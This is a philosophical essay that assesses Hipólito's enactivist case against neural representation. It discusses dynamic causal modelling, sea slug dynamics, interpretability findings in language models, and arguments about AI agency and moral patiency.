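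Calculating the evidence exactly is usually too hard, so the software minimises a free energy that bounds it. The free energy principle uses the same kind of quantity, but here a statistical program is minimising it, which leaves open whether brains do anything similar.

Hipólito contrasts DCM with structural causal modelling, which describes a network as a diagram of arrows without loops. She classes DCM with models that reject neural representations, and structural causal modelling with models that assume them. DCM has the advantage of allowing loops, such as the one the return link creates. But neither method requires or rules out neural representations. An epidemiologist can draw a loop-free diagram of smoking and cancer without supposing that lungs represent anything. A neuroscientist who thinks that area MT represents motion can use DCM to estimate how strongly MT drives its neighbours.

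### The model Hipólito adapts

The model at the centre of her account comes from Zarghami and Friston's *Dynamic effective connectivity* (2020). They wanted to explain why patterns of brain activity form and dissolve even when a person is lying in a scanner with nothing to do. In their model the brain passes through a small number of hidden states, each with its own pattern of connections. Hipólito describes how the model generates predicted recordings:

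1. A transition matrix gives the probability of moving from each hidden state to each of the others.
2. The matrix and the previous state together determine how probable each state is now, and the model selects one at random according to those probabilities.
3. The selected state has its own typical set of connection strengths.
4. A little random variation turns these into the strengths for one particular stretch of time.
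5. From those strengths, the model predicts how the signals from different regions will vary together.

Researchers then work backwards from real recordings to the states, transitions and connections that probably produced them. *State-Dependent Effective Connectivity in Resting-State fMRI* gives an example of a similar scheme, a simulated network of four regions that moves between three states, staying 20 seconds in each. The second region suppresses the first in two of the states, with strengths of −0.36 and −0.57, and excites it in the third, with a strength of 0.13.

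Zarghami and Friston also assume that the states follow one another in a stable heteroclinic cycle, a loop through several unstable points. Safron, Klimaj and Hipólito (2022), in *On the Importance of Being Flexible*, illustrate instability with a pendulum, which tends not to stay upright. In the cycle, a system lingers near one unstable point, moves quickly to the next, and eventually returns to the first. This would account for patterns of brain activity that are recognisable but never last.

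Hipólito's description of the model contains two mistakes that could mislead a reader. She calls part of it a "hidden Markov blanket" but seems to mean a hidden Markov model, a term she uses correctly once and that appears among the original paper's keywords. In a hidden Markov model, the states are not observed directly, and the probability of the next state depends only on the present one. A Markov blanket is a different concept, the boundary in the free energy principle.

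She also correctly writes the joint probability of the data V and the parameters A as P(V, A) = P(V | A)P(A), but then calls P(A) the model evidence. P(A) is the prior, the probability of the parameters before seeing the data. The evidence is P(V), found by summing P(V | A)P(A) over every possible value of A. If P(A) were the evidence, no recording could be used to favour one model over another. Neither mistake damages her philosophical argument, which doesn't depend on these details.

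More importantly, she overstates what Zarghami and Friston had shown. She writes that the model has predictive and explanatory power, but their abstract describes a more preliminary test, in which they simulated recordings from known values and used the method to recover those values. Success in such a test shows that the method works if brains behave as the model assumes, but not that they do. The general idea has better support from *Dynamic effective connectivity in resting state fMRI*, which compared models of real scans and found far more evidence for those in which connections change over time than for those in which they don't.

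### Whether the dynamics belong to the brain

Even a well-tested dynamic causal model combines data with a theory of how the data arose, so under her own rule Hipólito can't conclude from its success that the brain has the model's hidden states and cycles. She partly accepts this, since she says that the model doesn't represent its target. But she also says that dynamic causal modelling provides an understanding of neural activity as "enactive and dynamically situated", and she treats it as undeniable that this activity is dynamic and complex.

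Hipólito could defend herself by separating the detailed claims from the broad claim that brain activity changes in ways that depend on its present state and on outside influences. Researchers can check the broad claim without an elaborate model, but it is also true of storms and pocket calculators. Safron and colleagues themselves write that any natural system can be described as a dynamical system. Because the description fits everything, it can't show that brains lack representations.

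The detailed claims would describe something distinctive about brains, but researchers reach them through models that deliberately leave things out. For instance, *Impact of PSA- versus STN-DBS on effective connectivity in Parkinson’s disease* uses DCM to compare two targets for deep brain stimulation. The model omits the pallidum, a region the patients' brains do contain, mainly to keep the results comparable with earlier work. Hipólito could reply that good evidence supports some parts of a dynamical model but not others. But then good evidence could also support the representational parts of a theory.

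The two kinds of description may also both be correct. In *Predicting Adaptive Behavior in the Environment from Central Nervous System Dynamics*, Proekt, Wong and colleagues (2008) studied how the sea slug *Aplysia* feeds. It pulls long strips of seaweed into its mouth and pushes them out if they prove inedible. The researchers used 466 recordings of the nerve activity that drives these movements, made in tissue removed from the animal. The same stimulus could trigger swallowing at one time and rejection at another, depending on the tissue's internal state.

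Proekt and colleagues reproduced the recordings with a simple dynamical model. One variable, B, ranges from 1 for swallowing to −1 for rejection and drifts slowly toward whichever behaviour recent stimuli favour. Another, M, builds up during swallowing and makes a later switch to rejection much faster. In simulations, the model performed best in environments like those where the slugs live, and the researchers confirmed key predictions in real animals.

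This is very close to the kind of explanation Hipólito wants, because it treats the nervous system and its surroundings as one coupled system and explains behaviour by the fit between them. But Proekt and colleagues call M a memory, describe the slow dynamics as an internal model that predicts an uncertain environment, and say that the slug follows an internal goal when it ignores its senses and expels a strip. Hipólito can answer that these are the researchers' labels and that the equations would give the same results without them.

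The slug research suggests that trying to settle whether cognition requires representation can be useful. The idea that the slug's nervous system predicts an uncertain environment led the researchers to test how well its dynamics perform that task, and in which environments. Rowlands (2017), in *Arguing about representation*, thinks that trying to settle the question has no practical or theoretical use.

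Hipólito has left some room for both descriptions. In an article published nine days after *Cognition Without Neural Representation*, she, Safron and Klimaj make a strong case for replacing representations with dynamics, but they acknowledge that brains could be hybrids with representational and non-representational parts. They add that the parts that seem representational might instead be highly connected structures that are good at organizing the rest.

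### Thinking about absent things

Representations seem hardest to do without when explaining how people think about absent things. Someone planning next year's holiday, for example, can't watch it the way someone catching a ball can watch the ball. Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio raised this objection in 1994, and Keijzer lists it among the standard replies to the dynamical approach. According to the objection, dynamicists' examples mostly concern movement, whereas thought, language and memory need representations.

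Golonka and Wilson (2019), in *Ecological Representations*, take the problem seriously even though they come from ecological psychology, a tradition that rejects representations. One of their examples is a person in a tree who moves because the wind makes them worry that a branch might fall. No branch has fallen, so the person can't be responding to a fallen branch. They argue that other non-representational theories lack a mechanism for such cases. They propose that patterns in light and sound, which depend lawfully on the things that produce them, cause activity in the nervous system that can help to stand in for distant or absent things. They accept that one can call this activity representation. Keijzer also expects a fully dynamical theory to contain entities that resemble representations, but he would give them a different name because they would play a different role.

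Hipólito argues that only people who have grown up with symbols can represent absent things, because representing is a learned skill. The neuroscientist John Krakauer makes a similar distinction, saying that an arctic fox survives perfectly well without worrying about what ice is, but that humans undoubtedly have representational capacities. On Hipólito's view, planning a holiday depends on words, calendars and maps that the planner learned to use from other people, and the planner, not the planner's neurons, represents the holiday.

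This explanation works better for holidays than for memory. The monkeys in the delay experiments had no language, but they could look towards the place where a cue had flashed many seconds earlier. An enactivist can consistently say that the lingering activity in their brains merely influences the next eye movement, as M influences the sea slug's feeding, and has no content that could be true or false. But people also remember silently where they left their keys, with no map or calendar in view. Culture may explain how they became able to have thoughts that can be true or false, but a dynamical account would still have to explain how the activity in their brains now leads them to the keys rather than to the umbrella.

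## What follows for artificial neural networks and machine minds

Hipólito's 2022 paper is about brains, but it also undercuts one argument for machine minds. In *Cognition Without Neural Representation* she quotes a definition of the computational theory of mind on which simulating a mind on a computer is enough to produce one. The reasoning behind it is short:

1. A mind is a certain kind of computation.
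2. A computer could carry out that computation.
3. So a computer that carried it out would have a mind.

Hipólito rejects the claim that the brain computes. Without that claim, running the right program is no longer enough for a mind. But a machine might still have a mind for some other reason, such as the way its body works. Her main argument shows only that a good computational model doesn't prove that the brain computes, so the claim could still be true. Her argument also doesn't settle whether a simulated mind would be like a simulated storm, which makes nothing wet, or like a simulated pocket calculator, which really does add.

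Maturana's definition of cognition is stricter. In the passage Hipólito quotes, a living system stays alive through its fit with its surroundings. A language model, which is a network trained to continue text, does not keep itself going in this way. Its servers keep running even if it answers badly, and people supply the power and replace broken parts. Taken literally, Maturana's definition excludes any machine that isn't alive. Hipólito's formal version refers only to "the system", so it would include an artificial system that kept itself going.

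### Artificial networks as habits

Hipólito's argument about models doesn't carry over directly to artificial neural networks. A model of the brain is different from the brain, but an artificial network is itself a computation, and engineers can read every number in it. Philosophers still dispute whether its internal states represent anything.

In *Rejecting Cognitivism*, Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito (2023) deny that artificial neural networks represent things in the world. PhilPeople lists the journal version under a milder title, *An Alternative to Cognitivism*. The paper discusses networks that pass an input through layers of simple units. Training adjusts the weights, which are the strengths of the connections between units, until the outputs suit the task. After that the weights stay fixed, and each new input produces its own pattern of activity in the units.

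An engineer decides what each mark on a Turing machine's tape stands for, but nobody decides what the units in a neural network's middle layers stand for. Cognitivists suppose that the network learns its own symbols, and Beckmann and colleagues think cognitivists suppose this for philosophical rather than technical reasons. In Beckmann and colleagues' view, running the network on an ordinary computer changes nothing, because the programmer never chose a meaning for the numbers in the computer's memory.

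Engineers have a practical reason to talk about representations. They can train a network on one task, show it a new image, and record the activity in its next-to-last layer as a list of numbers, called an embedding. They can then use the embedding to sort images in a different task. Beckmann and colleagues reply that an embedding belongs to one particular image, not to a general property. They add that it is a representation only for the engineer who chose to use it, and that nobody can recover the exact image from it. Its usefulness shows only that the pattern of activity contains relevant material, which may not break down into meaningful parts.

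Some of this is weak, because a sketch map is also specific to one city and nobody could rebuild the city from it, yet it still represents the city. The point about usefulness is better, since being useful to an engineer is different from being used by the network. But the network's final layer does use those activations to produce its answer.

Beckmann and colleagues explain neural networks by comparing them with human experience rather than by appealing to representation. They draw on phenomenology, the description of experience from the first-person point of view, and especially on the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty. He held that past experiences settle into habits, as particles settle at the bottom of a liquid, rather than being stored one by one. Beckmann and colleagues think training a network is similar. The examples change the weights, and all the weights then help process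 each new input.

Beckmann and colleagues' best-developed example is RotNet, a network that learns to identify a photograph's rotation as 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Maps of its activity show that it responds strongly to faces. They compare this with an experiment by the psychologist Max Wertheimer, in which a person looked at a room through a mirror that tilted it by 45 degrees. After a few minutes the room suddenly looked upright. Merleau-Ponty thought that objects, and faces in particular, served as anchors for this shift. RotNet seems to have learned to use faces in the same way.

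Beckmann and colleagues extend the comparison to imagination. Jean-Paul Sartre observed that someone can picture the Pantheon without being able to count its columns, which would be odd if the mental image were a stored copy. A technique called DeepDream produces similarly vague images by adjusting random noise until it strongly activates a network trained to recognise, say, a particular animal. Beckmann and colleagues suggest that when a person imagines something red, they likewise reactivate the process that normally lets them see red. They admit the important difference that a network's processing lacks the flow of time in lived perception.

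The comparison with RotNet is suggestive, but it shows only that a network and a person can rely on the same cue. A cognitivist could say that both represent faces. RotNet's makers would probably agree, since their paper's title describes the method as "unsupervised representation learning". Beckmann and colleagues also point out that a network trained on upright faces would fail on inverted ones, whereas a system that translated the image into symbols could turn it upright. This counts against symbolic representations, but a system that used picture-like representations could fail in the same way.

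### Evidence from inside language models

Beckmann and colleagues call networks "non-decomposable", meaning that nobody can break their workings down into operations on symbols. In 2023 they thought such a breakdown was "nowhere near". Mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal processes behind a network's behaviour, is the field that has tried hardest to decompose networks.

Beckmann has since helped to make the opposing case. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Beckmann and Queloz argue that language models form internal representations that work much like human concepts. Their main example is a 2024 study by Templeton and colleagues of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that redescribes a model's activity as a combination of a few items, called features, from a very long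 list. They found millions of features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

They first looked at what activated this feature. It responded to phrases such as "the colored bridge in SF", to mentions of the bridge in several languages, and to pictures of it. It activated most strongly only when the input included the bridge, which suggested that it wasn't a feature for bridges or landmarks in general.

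The researchers then fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum. When someone asked the unaltered model about its physical form, it answered that it had none because it was an AI. The altered model answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described its orange colour and cables. It also brought conversations on other subjects back to the bridge.

This resembles the experiment in which a current in area MT biased monkeys towards reporting motion that wasn't on the screen. In both cases, researchers artificially raised activity that normally accompanies something, which caused a predictable error about that thing. The model's answers therefore depend on the feature, so it is more than a correlation that researchers noticed.

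When Beckmann and colleagues rejected representations in 2023, they had in mind the symbols of a Turing machine, which are separate and which an engineer can change one at a time. The feature still differs from those symbols. It is a direction in the space of possible activity, and it can be more or less active. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) explains that features with similar directions often interfere, so changing one also changes the influence of others.

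But the feature does fit the broader definition of a representation, which doesn't require symbols. Beckmann and Queloz add that training is a form of selection, so it can give a feature the function of tracking the bridge. If so, activation in the wrong circumstances is an error. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) accordingly treats explanations that use features as representational.

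Hipólito could answer that "Golden Gate Bridge" is the researchers' label. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) gives her some support, noting that researchers usually call any meaningful information they can extract from a network's activity a feature, and that this doesn't commit them to hidden factors in the world that generated the data. The feature might also concern only the patterns of words and pixels that go with the bridge, not the bridge itself. But neither point changes the result of the intervention. The 2023 paper was right about symbols but concluded too quickly that networks don't represent.

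Its claim about decomposition has held up better for whole models than for their parts. Researchers have worked out how small networks do modular arithmetic, the kind used on a clock face. Beckmann and Queloz also describe "grokking", in which a network that has long appeared only to memorise examples suddenly begins to solve new ones, and its internal organisation becomes simpler. Large models are much harder to decompose. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that the gap between what models can do and what researchers understand about how they do it may widen as models grow.

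### Agency and moral status

Hipólito's later work focuses more on how a network relates to the world than on what is inside it. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue that current AI lacks even the basic agency of a bacterium. Springer published the paper as a book chapter in 2026, with "Artificial Intelligence (AI)" in the title shortened to "AI", and the chapter's abstract makes the same claims about current systems.

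A bacterium constantly adjusts its movements and its internal chemistry to stay alive. Formosa and colleagues take this to be agency in its simplest form, and borrow three criteria for it from Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders. An agent must respond to its environment, act without constant direction from outside, and change its behaviour through experience. They think AI systems fall short because these systems pursue objectives set by people, can't learn from events as they happen, and can't go beyond their training.

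The first of these reasons needs more work, because a bacterium didn't choose its goal either. Evolution gave it the tendency to survive, much as engineers give a network its objective. The relevant difference must be that the bacterium's goal concerns its own continued existence, which brings the argument back to self-maintenance.

Full autonomy demands much more, since an agent must set its own goals, choose among worthwhile options, and be able to criticise and revise its own values. Formosa and colleagues compare AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, because others imposed the systems' "values" on them. The systems also cannot question those values.

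Formosa and colleagues are more open to the idea of a machine that acts morally. They start with a toaster that has a warning light to prevent burns. Its designers had an ethical aim, but the toaster doesn't deliberate. A future system might be able to identify the moral considerations in many unfamiliar situations, weigh conflicting principles and act on the result. They think such a system could have a limited kind of moral agency without being conscious, particularly if its makers combined training with explicit ethical rules.

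Formosa and colleagues still think nobody would owe moral duties to a non-conscious machine. Philosophers call a being that is owed such duties a moral patient. A bear, for example, is a moral patient because torturing it would be wrong, even though it isn't to blame for stealing food from campers. Formosa and colleagues argue that a moral patient must be conscious, because it must be able to register that something has helped or harmed its interests. On their view, a non-conscious machine could be a moral agent without being a moral patient, a combination that Floridi and Sanders had dismissed as "utterly unrealistic".

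This conclusion assumes that moral deliberation doesn't require consciousness and that moral patiency does, and both assumptions are disputed. Formosa and colleagues say that they are exploring the first without defending it, and that the second needs a fuller defence. They also note that ecosystems may be a problem for the second, since some people think we have duties to them.

Hipólito criticised AI more broadly in *The Eigenvector Trap*, a talk at Deakin University in September 2025 (Hipólito, 2025). According to the abstract, she argued that AI systems fall into an "Optimisation Trap", in which they become more accurate but less adaptable. In her account, they sort inputs rigidly into known categories and fail when a situation differs from their training data. She thinks more data, larger models and reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, would not solve the problem.

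The 2025 talk is hard to reconcile with the 2023 paper. The talk treats AI's failure outside its training data as a difference from people, who learn through their bodies, whereas the paper took a network's failure with upside-down faces as a similarity, because Merleau-Ponty had described how monstrous an inverted face looks to us. The paper also describes training as a search for an "optimal grip" on data, which sounds much closer to a living creature's engagement with the world than the later chapter allows.

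Hipólito can remove part of the tension. The 2023 paper compares particular processes, such as recognising a tilted room, and never claims that a network has experiences or is an agent. A network could resemble one habit without being part of anything that lives by its habits. But the comparison is then much less informative about networks, because they lack the things that make a habit *lived*, such as a body and needs.

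### The factual claims in 2026

Recent results weaken some of the premises about what AI can do. In May 2026, The Decoder's article *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

The model had no existing disproof to copy. It may have combined techniques from its training data, but mathematicians also build on techniques they have learned. "Sorting inputs into known categories" describes this work poorly, and it's hard to maintain that AI can't go beyond its training. A system that makes discoveries in mathematics could still fail badly on another unfamiliar task, so these discoveries don't refute the milder claim that AI is often brittle.

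The claim that AI can't adapt to its surroundings also needs qualifying. Researchers have used language models to steer robots, for example. A model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so it may not learn anything lasting from the experience, but it can still use what has just happened to choose its next step. Formosa and colleagues accept that current systems can process feedback and adjust their behaviour, but they don't distinguish this short-term adjustment from lasting learning.

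Neither example shows that a machine sets its own goals. People choose the robots' tasks, and Erdős had posed the mathematical question long before the model existed. The examples do suggest that a system can be flexible about how it reaches a goal someone else has given it, so "rigid" fairly describes at most its goals.

Neither example shows self-maintenance. The continued existence of OpenAI's model didn't depend on the proof, and a language model that steers a robot doesn't have to keep itself running by doing so. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) draws the same contrast between organisms, which regulate their behaviour to stay within the limits of survival, and most artificial systems, which follow objectives set from outside. Neither example is evidence about consciousness, so the premise that moral patiency requires consciousness is also unaffected.

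Machines might eventually be able to maintain themselves, however. Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, want AI researchers to adopt enactive ideas about perception and cognition. Hossaini, of the Department of Engineering at King's College London, thinks digital systems with biological-style agency are a more plausible threat than an uncontrollable superintelligence, and points out that bacteria and insects had robust agency long before advanced intelligence evolved. If engineers built a machine that had to keep itself going, one of Hipólito's main reasons for denying agency to AI would no longer apply to it.

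### Whether living matter is necessary

Some biologists think machines already share the essentials of cognition. Hartl, Pio-Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization*, define cognition without reference to any particular material. By their definition, a cognitive system builds an internal space of possibilities, revises it with experience, and moves through it towards a goal by reducing error.

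One example Hartl and colleagues give is the planarian flatworm. Barium makes its head degenerate, but it grows a new head that tolerates barium, even though flatworms don't encounter the chemical in the wild. The researchers describe this as a search through possible patterns of gene activity. They think language models do something comparable when they turn words into embeddings and refine them in context.

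Michael Levin is one of the co-authors. In 2022, Hipólito used his model of computing in non-neural tissue to argue that biological computation is nothing like a computer's. Here Levin's group argues for a principle, using flatworms and language models as examples of it. Hipólito could reply that one description can fit two very different things, just as a computational model can fit both brains and weather. This objection is reasonable, but it applies better to the flatworm than to the language model, whose embeddings are part of the machine and not just part of a scientist's description of it.

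Hartl and colleagues' definition of cognition is also very broad. A thermostat meets at least half of it by reducing the difference between the actual and desired temperature. A simple thermostat doesn't meet their requirement that the system also revise its internal space, but a system could meet the whole definition without anything mattering to it.

In Hipólito's view, the meaning in AI comes from people. *The Human Roots of Artificial Intelligence*, her 2024 commentary on the philosopher Susan Schneider's book *Artificial You*, opens with a quotation from the theorist Karen Barad, who describes technologies as practices that help to shape the world rather than mere tools. According to her institutional profile at IFILNOVA, Hipólito studies AI as "an emergent property of individuals interacting in complex, smart societies".

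In *Beyond control*, Hipólito and Podosky (2025) draw a political conclusion from a similar starting point. They argue that AI seems out of control because of who holds power over it, and that the serious dangers come from people and organisations whose aims may conflict with the public interest. This is a useful reminder that people build and run these systems. But a system's origins in human culture don't show that it lacks a mind, since children also learn their language and many of their concepts from other people.

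Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, offer a better reason to distinguish children from language models. They are enactivists too, and they describe language as something people do together, with gestures, pauses and silences as well as words. Text records only part of this. They argue that language models lack a body, don't participate in shared activities as people do, and aren't precarious. A precarious system's own processes tend to make it fall apart, so it has to keep acting to hold itself together.

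Their example is "algospeak", the altered vocabulary that people use online to get past automated moderation. People who invent these words may lose an audience or a livelihood if the words fail, while a language model that produces the same words risks nothing. This argument doesn't depend on AI being rigid or bad at unfamiliar problems, so the 2026 results don't undermine it.

Birhane and McGann compare language models to an Airbus, which tells us little about how a hummingbird flies. The comparison is a good argument against treating a language model as a theory of human speech. It is a weaker argument against the possibility of machine minds, because an Airbus and a hummingbird both fly, even though they do so differently.
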